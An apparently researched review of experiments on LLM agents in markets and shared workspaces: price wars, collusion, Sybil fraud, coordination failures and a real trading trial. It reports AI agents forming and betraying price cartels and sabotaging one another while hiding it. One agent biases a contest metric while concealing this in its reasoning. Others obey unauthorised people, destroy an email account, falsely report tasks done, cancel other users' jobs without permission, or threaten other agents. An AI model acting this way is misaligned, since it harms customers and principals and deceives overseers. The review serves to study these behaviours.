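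When customers compared three firms each, the three models tested behaved very differently:

| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Once most of them had closed, the survivor raised its price to more than three times the cost.

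Some firms were also told never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. With Gemini, the share of firms that went bankrupt fell to 7%, but only when all five had this instruction. When customers compared all five firms instead of three, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even if every firm had the instruction. Comparing prices usually helps customers, but here it also gave firms more reason to undercut each other. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

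Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Competitors without this training also benefited, because the trained firms didn't follow when others cut prices. However, the opponents were fixed copies of the original model, and a rival that kept learning might find a way to exploit a firm that never responds to price cuts.

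The trained model also ranked first among 20 models on a score the experimenters designed for "economic alignment". This evidence is weakened because the training rewarded much of what the score measures. The score's welfare component counts the firms that survive, and no component measures what customers pay, so a cartel that kept every firm in business at a steady, high price could score well.

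A second market in *Agent Bazaar* tested reputation. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, but one dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers. It advertised bad cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each false identity. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When an identity's rating fell below 30%, the agent replaced it with a new one rated 80%. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

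Fake sellers received less than 5% of buyers' money when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but their purchases fell from about ten to six per round. Some of that fall was sensible, since only three honest sellers remained. Training raised the share of fake listings that a buyer detected from 88% to 92%, a much smaller improvement than in the price war.

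### Whether prices reach the competitive level

The *competitive price* is the one at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people approached this price by trading with each other, although none of them knew what it was. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with language models.

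Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each trade at most one unit per round. The buyers' reservation prices are $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25, and so are the sellers'. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so this is the competitive price. Those six buyers would gain

1.25 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 = $3.75

and the sellers would gain the same, which makes the largest possible surplus $7.50.

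In each round, the program picks agents at random, up to 300 times. An agent can improve on the best current bid or ask, or accept the other side's best offer and trade immediately. The same agents play five rounds. These are the results for the fifth, averaged over ten runs for each model, next to Smith's figures for people:

| | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Efficiency |
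|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved steadily towards the competitive price, and even they remained about three times as spread out as people's. A market can have an average price near $2.00 and still work badly. In the first round, GPT-5.4's average was exactly $2.00, but its agents made so few trades that efficiency was only 47%.

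GPT-5.4's agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for the other side to move toward their price. If the best bid and the best ask are a dollar apart, closing the gap takes 100 such steps, and a round has at most 300 turns for all its trades. Struski and colleagues accept that the agents might have made more deals with more turns, but a slow market still wastes surplus while traders wait.

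Surprisingly, the smallest model did best. The experiment included only three models, so it can't show that smaller models generally trade better. But the result counts against assuming that more capable agents always make a market more efficient.

### Collusion without communication

Firms that compete on price may all earn more if none of them cuts prices too far. Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied this in a market with two firms in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020). Later researchers put language models in the same market.

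Both firms pay $1 per unit, and their products are similar but not identical, so a slightly higher price loses some customers but not all. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

s = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the 1 at the end represents people who buy nothing. A tiny price rise earns the firm more from each of its remaining customers but loses some of the others. When it chooses its best price, the two effects are equal:

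s = (p − 1) × s(1 − s)/0.25

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

If both firms do this, each charges about $1.47 and serves 47% of potential customers. This is the competitive benchmark, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would raise both prices together, because some customers who left one product would buy the other. The formula becomes

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s)

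and the price is about $1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns $22.29 per period at the competitive price and $33.75 at the monopoly price.

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If one charges $1.92, the other maximizes its profit for a single period by charging about $1.66, which earns it roughly $41 and leaves the first with $20. If both then return to $1.47 permanently, the firm that cheated gains about $7 once and loses more than $11 in every later period. High prices can last if each firm expects the other to punish a price cut and cares enough about future profits.

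Calvano's agents used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, and started with no information about the market. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and they couldn't communicate. But such programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit them, so firms seemed unlikely to use them this way.

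Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was an AI. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could write notes for its next decision.

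Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices, though agents charged more than the competitive price under both versions. When the instructions said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", the average price was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they instead told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", prices were considerably higher, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

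Agents with the first version also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the extra information didn't cause the difference. The result held when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. The problem also remained with a much newer model. In a later revision of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the instruction about profitability, and its average price was $1.79, with a median of $1.72.

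Something similar happened in auctions where two agents bid for an item that both valued equally. Competition should drive the bids up to that value and leave no profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often made almost no profit, but those reminded that lower bids cost less made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. In another experiment, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several goods to sell, and they divided the market among themselves.

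### Whether high prices prove collusion

The agents in Fish's experiment often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, the experimenters went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. On average, it charged about 4 cents more than before. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The reasoning therefore had an effect, but a small one compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

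There was less evidence of strong punishment. When the competitor charged 10 cents less, an agent with the profitability instruction cut its next price by only about 1 cent on average, and an agent reminded of the benefits of lower prices cut its price by about 0.2 cents. Such a weak response would hardly deter a rival that calculated well. When the two versions competed, the agent reminded of the benefits of lower prices charged less and earned more. The high prices may therefore depend more on agents expecting a price war than on actual retaliation. If so, a firm could profit by giving its agent more aggressive instructions, and competition might gradually bring prices down.

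Fish and colleagues call it *algorithmic collusion* whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing them to. This definition is useful for measuring harm to customers, but meeting it doesn't establish that the agents cooperated. Struski and colleagues point out that high prices alone can't prove collusion if language models miss the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. GPT-4 did find the most profitable price when it ran a monopoly, so it wasn't just bad at setting prices, but reacting to a competitor is harder than pricing alone.

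A company may also get false reassurance from its own model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it wouldn't, because collusion is illegal and unethical in many places.

### What happens when sellers can talk

Some experiments let sellers message each other, which makes an explicit agreement possible. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds, and GPT-4.1 ran all of them in most sessions. A unit cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer. Agrawal and colleagues took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price.

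| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a warning about oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could message each other, their private reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices became more similar. But they earned less, apparently because they held out for high prices and lost sales. Judging from the profits and prices, they made very roughly 43 of 150 possible sales, compared with about 79 without messages. The uncertainty ranges for the two average prices overlap, so these results don't establish that messaging raised the price buyers paid.

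The choice of $90 is also questionable. At any price between $80 and $100, all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell, so every price in that range is competitive in the usual sense. At $91, the sellers got slightly more than half the surplus, but that doesn't show that they raised the price above the competitive level.

Pressure had a much clearer effect. In a message, the chief executive threatened to "decommission" sellers that didn't maintain healthy margins and said the company was tracking their average sale price. Prices rose to about $96. Adding a warning that regulators were monitoring the messages made almost no difference. Some of the increase may simply reflect obedience, since the company was judging the sellers by price. The danger is still realistic, because a manager could easily give such an instruction without intending the agents to collude.

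Agents have made more elaborate deals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. Each agent starts with $500 and spends a simulated year running a vending machine at the same location as its competitors, trying to end with the most money. The agents can email one another under human names. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in a contest with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

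Later models didn't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

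In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Reece (2026) recounts that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. At $2.15, a seller with a third of the customers makes 65 cents per sale, or about 22 cents per customer in the market. If every customer switches to the cheapest machine, a seller charging $2.14 makes 64 cents per customer, nearly three times as much, until the others respond.

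These episodes show that recent models can propose, join and betray a cartel without being told to. The published accounts give no competitive or monopoly price for comparison, so it is unclear how much such cartels raise prices overall. The accounts also describe the most striking events in long runs. An agent whose only goal is to finish with the most money may treat price fixing as part of the game.

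### Price wars or collusion

At first sight, these simulations contradict each other:

| Simulation | Sellers | Can sellers talk? | Length | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-firm pricing game | 2 | No | 300 periods | Prices well above the competitive level |
| Agent Bazaar | 5 | No | 365 days | Price war with two of three models |
| Metal auction | 5 | Varied | 30 rounds | Prices near the midpoint, much higher under pressure |
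| Vending-Bench Arena | 3 or 4 in the cases above | Yes | One year | Cartels, some of them broken |

How prices change during a run explains part of the contradiction. In *Agent Bazaar*, price wars ended with a survivor charging over three times its costs, and in the vending contest, the cartel led directly to undercutting. Even a stable result can be hard to classify. Claude Sonnet 4.6's firms all survived while charging nearly twice their unit cost, which Karten and colleagues regard as a healthy market. But five firms could have covered their overheads by charging around $1.33, so a competition authority might suspect collusion.

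Experimenters have tested some possible explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the simulation the same. In *Agent Bazaar*, changing only the model determined whether most firms went bankrupt or none did. Changing the instructions also affected the results in both the two-firm game and the metal auction. Sellers tried harder to coordinate when they were allowed to talk, but the effect on the prices buyers paid is uncertain.

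The number of sellers is a plausible explanation that none of these experiments tested separately. Suppose n firms sell identical products and share a monopoly profit M equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of M once, after which competition drives all profits to zero. If w is again the weight an agent puts on the next period, cooperation can last when

(M/n)/(1 − w) ≥ M

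w ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a w of at least 0.5, but five need at least 0.8. This could explain why the two-firm game and *Agent Bazaar* had different results, but so could other differences between them. In *Agent Bazaar*, the products were identical and customers bought from the cheapest firm they saw, whereas in the two-firm game a firm with a higher price kept some of its customers. *Agent Bazaar*'s agents also saw only the last three days of their own results, compared with up to 100 periods in the two-firm game, which may have made it harder for them to notice where a price war was heading.

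The time horizon is also largely untested. In theory, agents compete harder if they care less about the future. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was $1.685, almost the same as the $1.689 without that instruction. But this didn't test a shorter game, because every run lasted 300 periods. Running the two-firm game with five firms, and *Agent Bazaar* with a longer price history, would show whether the number of sellers or their memory explains more of the difference.

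## Experiments in shared workspaces

The sellers in a simulated market know from the start that they have rivals. An agent doing office or programming work may not know that its actions affect anyone else. Suppose four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, each leave an agent in charge of some overnight computing jobs. The jobs need 288 million tokens in total (a token is a short piece of text that a language model processes), but the four share a budget of 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts

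100,000,000/320,000 ≈ 312 minutes

Nearly all the jobs take about 15 hours. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out after about five hours with almost nothing finished.

An easy compromise would be to run Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's, which would use 72 + 27 = 99 million tokens. Nadia needs her results for a product launch on Monday, whereas Omar's jobs are routine and Rosa can wait until Friday. But Nadia's agent has been told only what Nadia wants. To find the compromise, it has to notice the shortage, find out who else is using the budget and ask how much their jobs matter.

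This scenario is part of a larger experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Studies of this kind are closer to deployment than games are, because the agents use ordinary tools, such as a command line or a calendar, and their tasks can last for hours. The agents also get no table of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can read in the rules that its interests conflict with another's, but in a shared workspace it must notice the conflict before it can negotiate. The drawback of this realism is that the experimenters have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and their decision affects the results.

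### A group search for software flaws

The simplest kind of shared work is a search in which no agent depends on another. In the August 2026 study that also produced the 18 identical branch names, Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

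With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. This comparison is misleading, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could look anywhere. About half of its finds were outside the core code to which the separate agents were restricted. The last column and last row of this table are rough calculations from Anthropic's figures:

| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
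|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Group, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable when the scope is the same. The group still looks somewhat better in the last row, and its actual rate may be higher than shown because it spent some of its 27 million tokens elsewhere. But 21 finds are too few to conclude much from the difference.

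Anthropic also calls the methods complementary, since they found only 12 flaws in common. That is rather generous to the separate agents. Only nine of the 21 flaws they found were ones the group had missed, and they missed more than 95% of what the group found.

The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They may have done well because they shared what they learned, or because they were free to search where flaws were easiest to find. Giving separate agents the same freedom but no forum would show how much communication helped.

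### Work that overlaps

Cooperation is harder when one agent's work can break another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code through *pull requests*, which somebody must merge before they take effect. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles such as art director or play-tester, and some had one agent as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

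In groups of 80, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models tested, both shared code and merged most of their changes.

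Anthropic regards agents that stay in separate files as hardly working together at all. But human programmers also divide up projects to avoid conflicts, so little sharing isn't necessarily a failure. The quality of the games might have shown which approach was better, but they were all too poor to compare usefully.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

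### Agents that make the same choice

When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a program that renders realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to each other and chosen different projects, but many worked on similar ones and ran into similar problems.

This waste did little damage, but the same habit can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. As in the earlier example of the assistant that books every table in town, sending more requests makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but identical agents are likely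 to think of it at the same time.

Similar reasoning can help agents cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Cartels have also formed in other simulated markets.

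When the agents had no direct channel for communicating, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far the price stayed above the wholesale price, and Anthropic gives no average.

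### Knowledge that no single agent has

A group should be able to make better decisions than its members when each of them knows something different. Psychologists test this in people with *hidden-profile* tasks. Suppose four agents must choose between two houses. All of them know that the first house has a better kitchen and garden, but one agent also knows that its roof leaks, and another knows that a motorway will be built nearby. Pooling these facts would show them that the second house is better, but they will choose the first if they discuss only what they all know.

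Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, about hiring, investments and property. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because the facts all the agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

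Agents also need to know when to distrust each other. In another test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

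An agent that trusts everybody does badly in the test with the lying scout, but one that dismisses a lone dissenter will miss the leaking roof in the other test. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. People have courts, reputations and peer review to help them decide whom to believe. The agents in these tests had nothing similar, so the results may reflect the missing institutions as much as the models.

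### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one Anthropic experiment, three agents running on the same model had to rewrite the back end of the same web service in a new programming language. Each had to use a different language, so at most one could succeed. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

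The three agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. Whichever model they ran on, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though each was only following its instructions. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They grew more aggressive over time, and some tried to disguise what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, when one agent shut the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce among all three agents; and conflicts that were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

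In many of the successful runs, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than bad intentions. The agents then apologised, removed what they had used against each other and asked a human to decide. This was probably the best available outcome, because the mistake was in the instructions, which only the principals could correct.

However, a truce doesn't guarantee this. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the other two gracefully handed over the code.

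The losing agents thus abandoned their principals' instructions because of a rule that the agents had negotiated among themselves and one of them had biased in its own favour. Speed may also not have mattered to the principals, who might have chosen a language because their staff already knew it. The truce rate measures how often the agents stopped fighting, so a high rate does not show that they served their principals.

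### One agent for each user

Anthropic gave its three agents goals that no compromise could satisfy. Paliskara and colleagues studied the more common case in which people's requests compete but a good compromise exists. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which every user has a separate agent and the agents can send each other messages. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

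- In the computing environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget, as in Nadia's case.
- In the merge queue, four programmers want their changes in a software release, but the computers that run the tests can't check them all before the deadline.
- In the clinic, urgent patients ring a fully booked practice, which must move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.
- In the personal-assistant environment, 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request that affects the rest.

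The table gives the results for two Claude models. In the first two rows, the score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. In the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the last row, it is the share of orders or bookings that met the special request.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
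|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The team did worse in every case, but for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Larger teams also used more of their budget on jobs that never finished. Without messages, teams achieved 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

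Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them on the same cases. Agents without messaging could still read each other's notes and see the shared calendar, which may have been enough to coordinate.

Some of the clinic's scenarios divided the facts about a patient among several calls. In one, a man on the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's routine test. His daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. Teams did worse than the coordinator in these cases with all five models tested. Missing information explains only part of the failure, because for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in such cases, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. Opus 5 agents often booked patients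 for a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment.

Much of the personal assistants' trouble came from timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of cases, but had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The software held messages until an agent finished what it was doing, so the agent could place the order before the request reached it.

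### Which remedies worked

Paliskara and colleagues tried to fix each kind of failure. For the computing budget, they added a team leader with no jobs of its own, and every version of the leader improved the results. A leader told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not in groups of 16.

A leader was less useful elsewhere. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a leader without further guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most helped more. When the agents knew the priority order and the leader dropped the least important change at the start, teams averaged 97% with both models, though over only five runs per scenario.

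Clearer instructions were the best remedy in the clinic. They required the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on what they heard from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5.

For the personal assistants, the experimenters reran cases in which the team had ignored the special request. With Opus 5, rerunning them unchanged fixed 45.5%, and letting only a leader place the order fixed about as many, 47.4%. Having the software refuse an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%. Rules about consulting the others also helped, but teams with such rules still did much worse than the coordinator.

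Several of the repaired teams beat the coordinator, but the comparison wasn't fair, because the clinic coordinator didn't get the improved instructions and the merge queue coordinator didn't get the order of priority. A coordinator with the same help might have improved just as much. The results show that teams can recover from these failures, but not that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed single agent.

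The original gap might also have been smaller in clinics with other problems. While building the clinic scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well. This was meant to rule out tasks too difficult for any agent, but it also favours tasks that suit a coordinator.

A coordinator isn't always an option, either. Four colleagues may let one agent order their dinner, but rival firms won't tell a shared agent their reservation prices. Serving several people is also difficult in itself. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* explains that standard training rewards a model for satisfying a single user and so merges different people's wishes into one objective. The coordinators were far from perfect, too. With the computing budget, the one running on Sonnet 5 achieved only a third of the possible value.

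Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which would let others test new models and remedies. It will be expensive to use, because running an Opus 5 team once through every scenario takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

All the experiments described so far gave agents tasks with a score. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a more open-ended experiment. In February 2026, they gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and virtual machines, and put them in chat groups with people and other agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

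They often succeeded. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, gave away sensitive information and picked up unsafe practices from each other. In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. Several times, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

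Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible and didn't estimate how common they were. Their agents had more freedom than the makers of the software recommend, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents behave among manipulative people than about how they treat each other. But it did find problems that a scored task could easily have missed, such as the email reset, which nobody would have thought to include among the possible outcomes.

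### Whether more capable models cooperate better

Hammond and colleagues expected more capable agents to work together better when they share a goal, but were less hopeful about agents whose goals diverge. Anthropic's results seem to justify more optimism. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, was much better at pooling information and was harder to deceive. Newer models also completed more of their shared programming work. This pattern makes sense, because an agent that can work out what the others know and want has a better chance of recognising a misunderstanding.

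But Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and that Mythos models often succeeded in shutting the other agents out before making peace with them. In a real company, the damage done by then might outweigh the benefit of the truce.

A model's success on its own is also a poor predictor of its success in a team. In the clinic cases with scattered facts, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best coordinator of the five models, at 92.6%, but its teams scored only 56.9%, the largest drop. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, dividing the work lowered Opus 5's score by about 12 percentage points and Sonnet 5's by less than 4. In the game-building experiment, Sonnet 5, not Mythos Preview, was the model that both shared code and finished its work.

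It is also unclear whether capability caused the improvements. Newer models are more capable, but they were also trained differently, and a developer that sees its agents fighting may train the next model not to fight. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a theoretical paper from 2024, treats competence and the similarity of the players' preferences as separate influences on how well the principals do. If the truces came mostly from a disposition to make peace, improving only a model's competence wouldn't produce them. Researchers could test this by comparing models of similar ability but different training.

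Better cooperation isn't always good for others either. Anthropic's sellers cooperated very well at their customers' expense. In the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents became more effective by sharing methods on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the agents mostly interacted with others running on the same or related models. All of Anthropic's experiments used Claude models, and the three agents in the programming conflict were always copies of one model. When an agent proposes a truce to its copy, the copy will probably reason in much the same way. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from three developers, but each team ran on a single model. Their study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, since one of its three authors works there and the other two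 did the research in an Anthropic programme.

Models from different developers do seem to treat other agents differently. In the computing experiment, agents on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether the owner had agreed, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Runs that included this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so it wasn't simply bad for the group. For example, an agent that stops Omar's unimportant jobs without asking treats him badly but may save Nadia's launch.

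*coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also found a split between developers. When one agent had to get work out of another, all the models except Anthropic's escalated to threats. Threats were especially common when the first agent was a manager, although the models were then also more likely to recognise that they were in a test. These experiments don't show how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with an agent that threatens it.

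The 98% figure also depends on the conflict the researchers chose. All three agents could interfere with each other's work, which a company could prevent by limiting their permissions. Apart from its instructions, none had much reason to care which language won. Agents competing for a customer or a limited budget might give way less often. Repeating the experiment 120 times made the estimate for this conflict precise, but testing 120 different conflicts would have shown much more about how well the model cooperates.

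## Trials in which agents traded real goods for people

Anthropic has run two trials in which agents traded real goods for real people. Real people often want things they forgot to mention, and they can be pleased or annoyed by what an agent gets them. An invented principal, such as Nadia, whose computing jobs had to finish before Monday, wants only what the experimenter wrote down, and nobody can ask her whether her agent served her well.

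### A week of trading in an office

For the first trial, Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

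The agents traded on Slack, the company's chat program. Software called on them in random order, and each could then advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set procedure for haggling and couldn't consult the people they represented, even before committing them to a purchase. Anthropic says nobody should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

One buyer's agent, instructed to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent offered an old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller's agent did not try to get the full $100, even though revealing a limit should raise the price a buyer pays.

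Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People would exchange the goods in only one of the four markets. Participants didn't learn which market this was, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey about the results.

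The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals with a total value of just over $4,000. The average participant took part in about five deals, counting both purchases and sales. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, because its principal had said it could. After the trading, the participants met to exchange the goods.

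Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Participants had volunteered to let an AI system sell their belongings, so that figure would presumably be lower among people who hadn't. But the trial showed that agents can take a market from interview to handover without anyone approving the deals.

### What the stronger model was worth

Because chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, Anthropic could estimate what difference the model made. The p-value in this table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made none:

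| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is considerable. A person who made five deals would lose around $13 by having the weaker agent, and would probably make fewer deals as well.

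A simple comparison of average prices would have been misleading because the deals involved different goods. The average price was $24.18 when Opus represented the seller and Haiku represented the buyer, compared with $18.63 when Opus represented both, but the first group may have contained more expensive goods.

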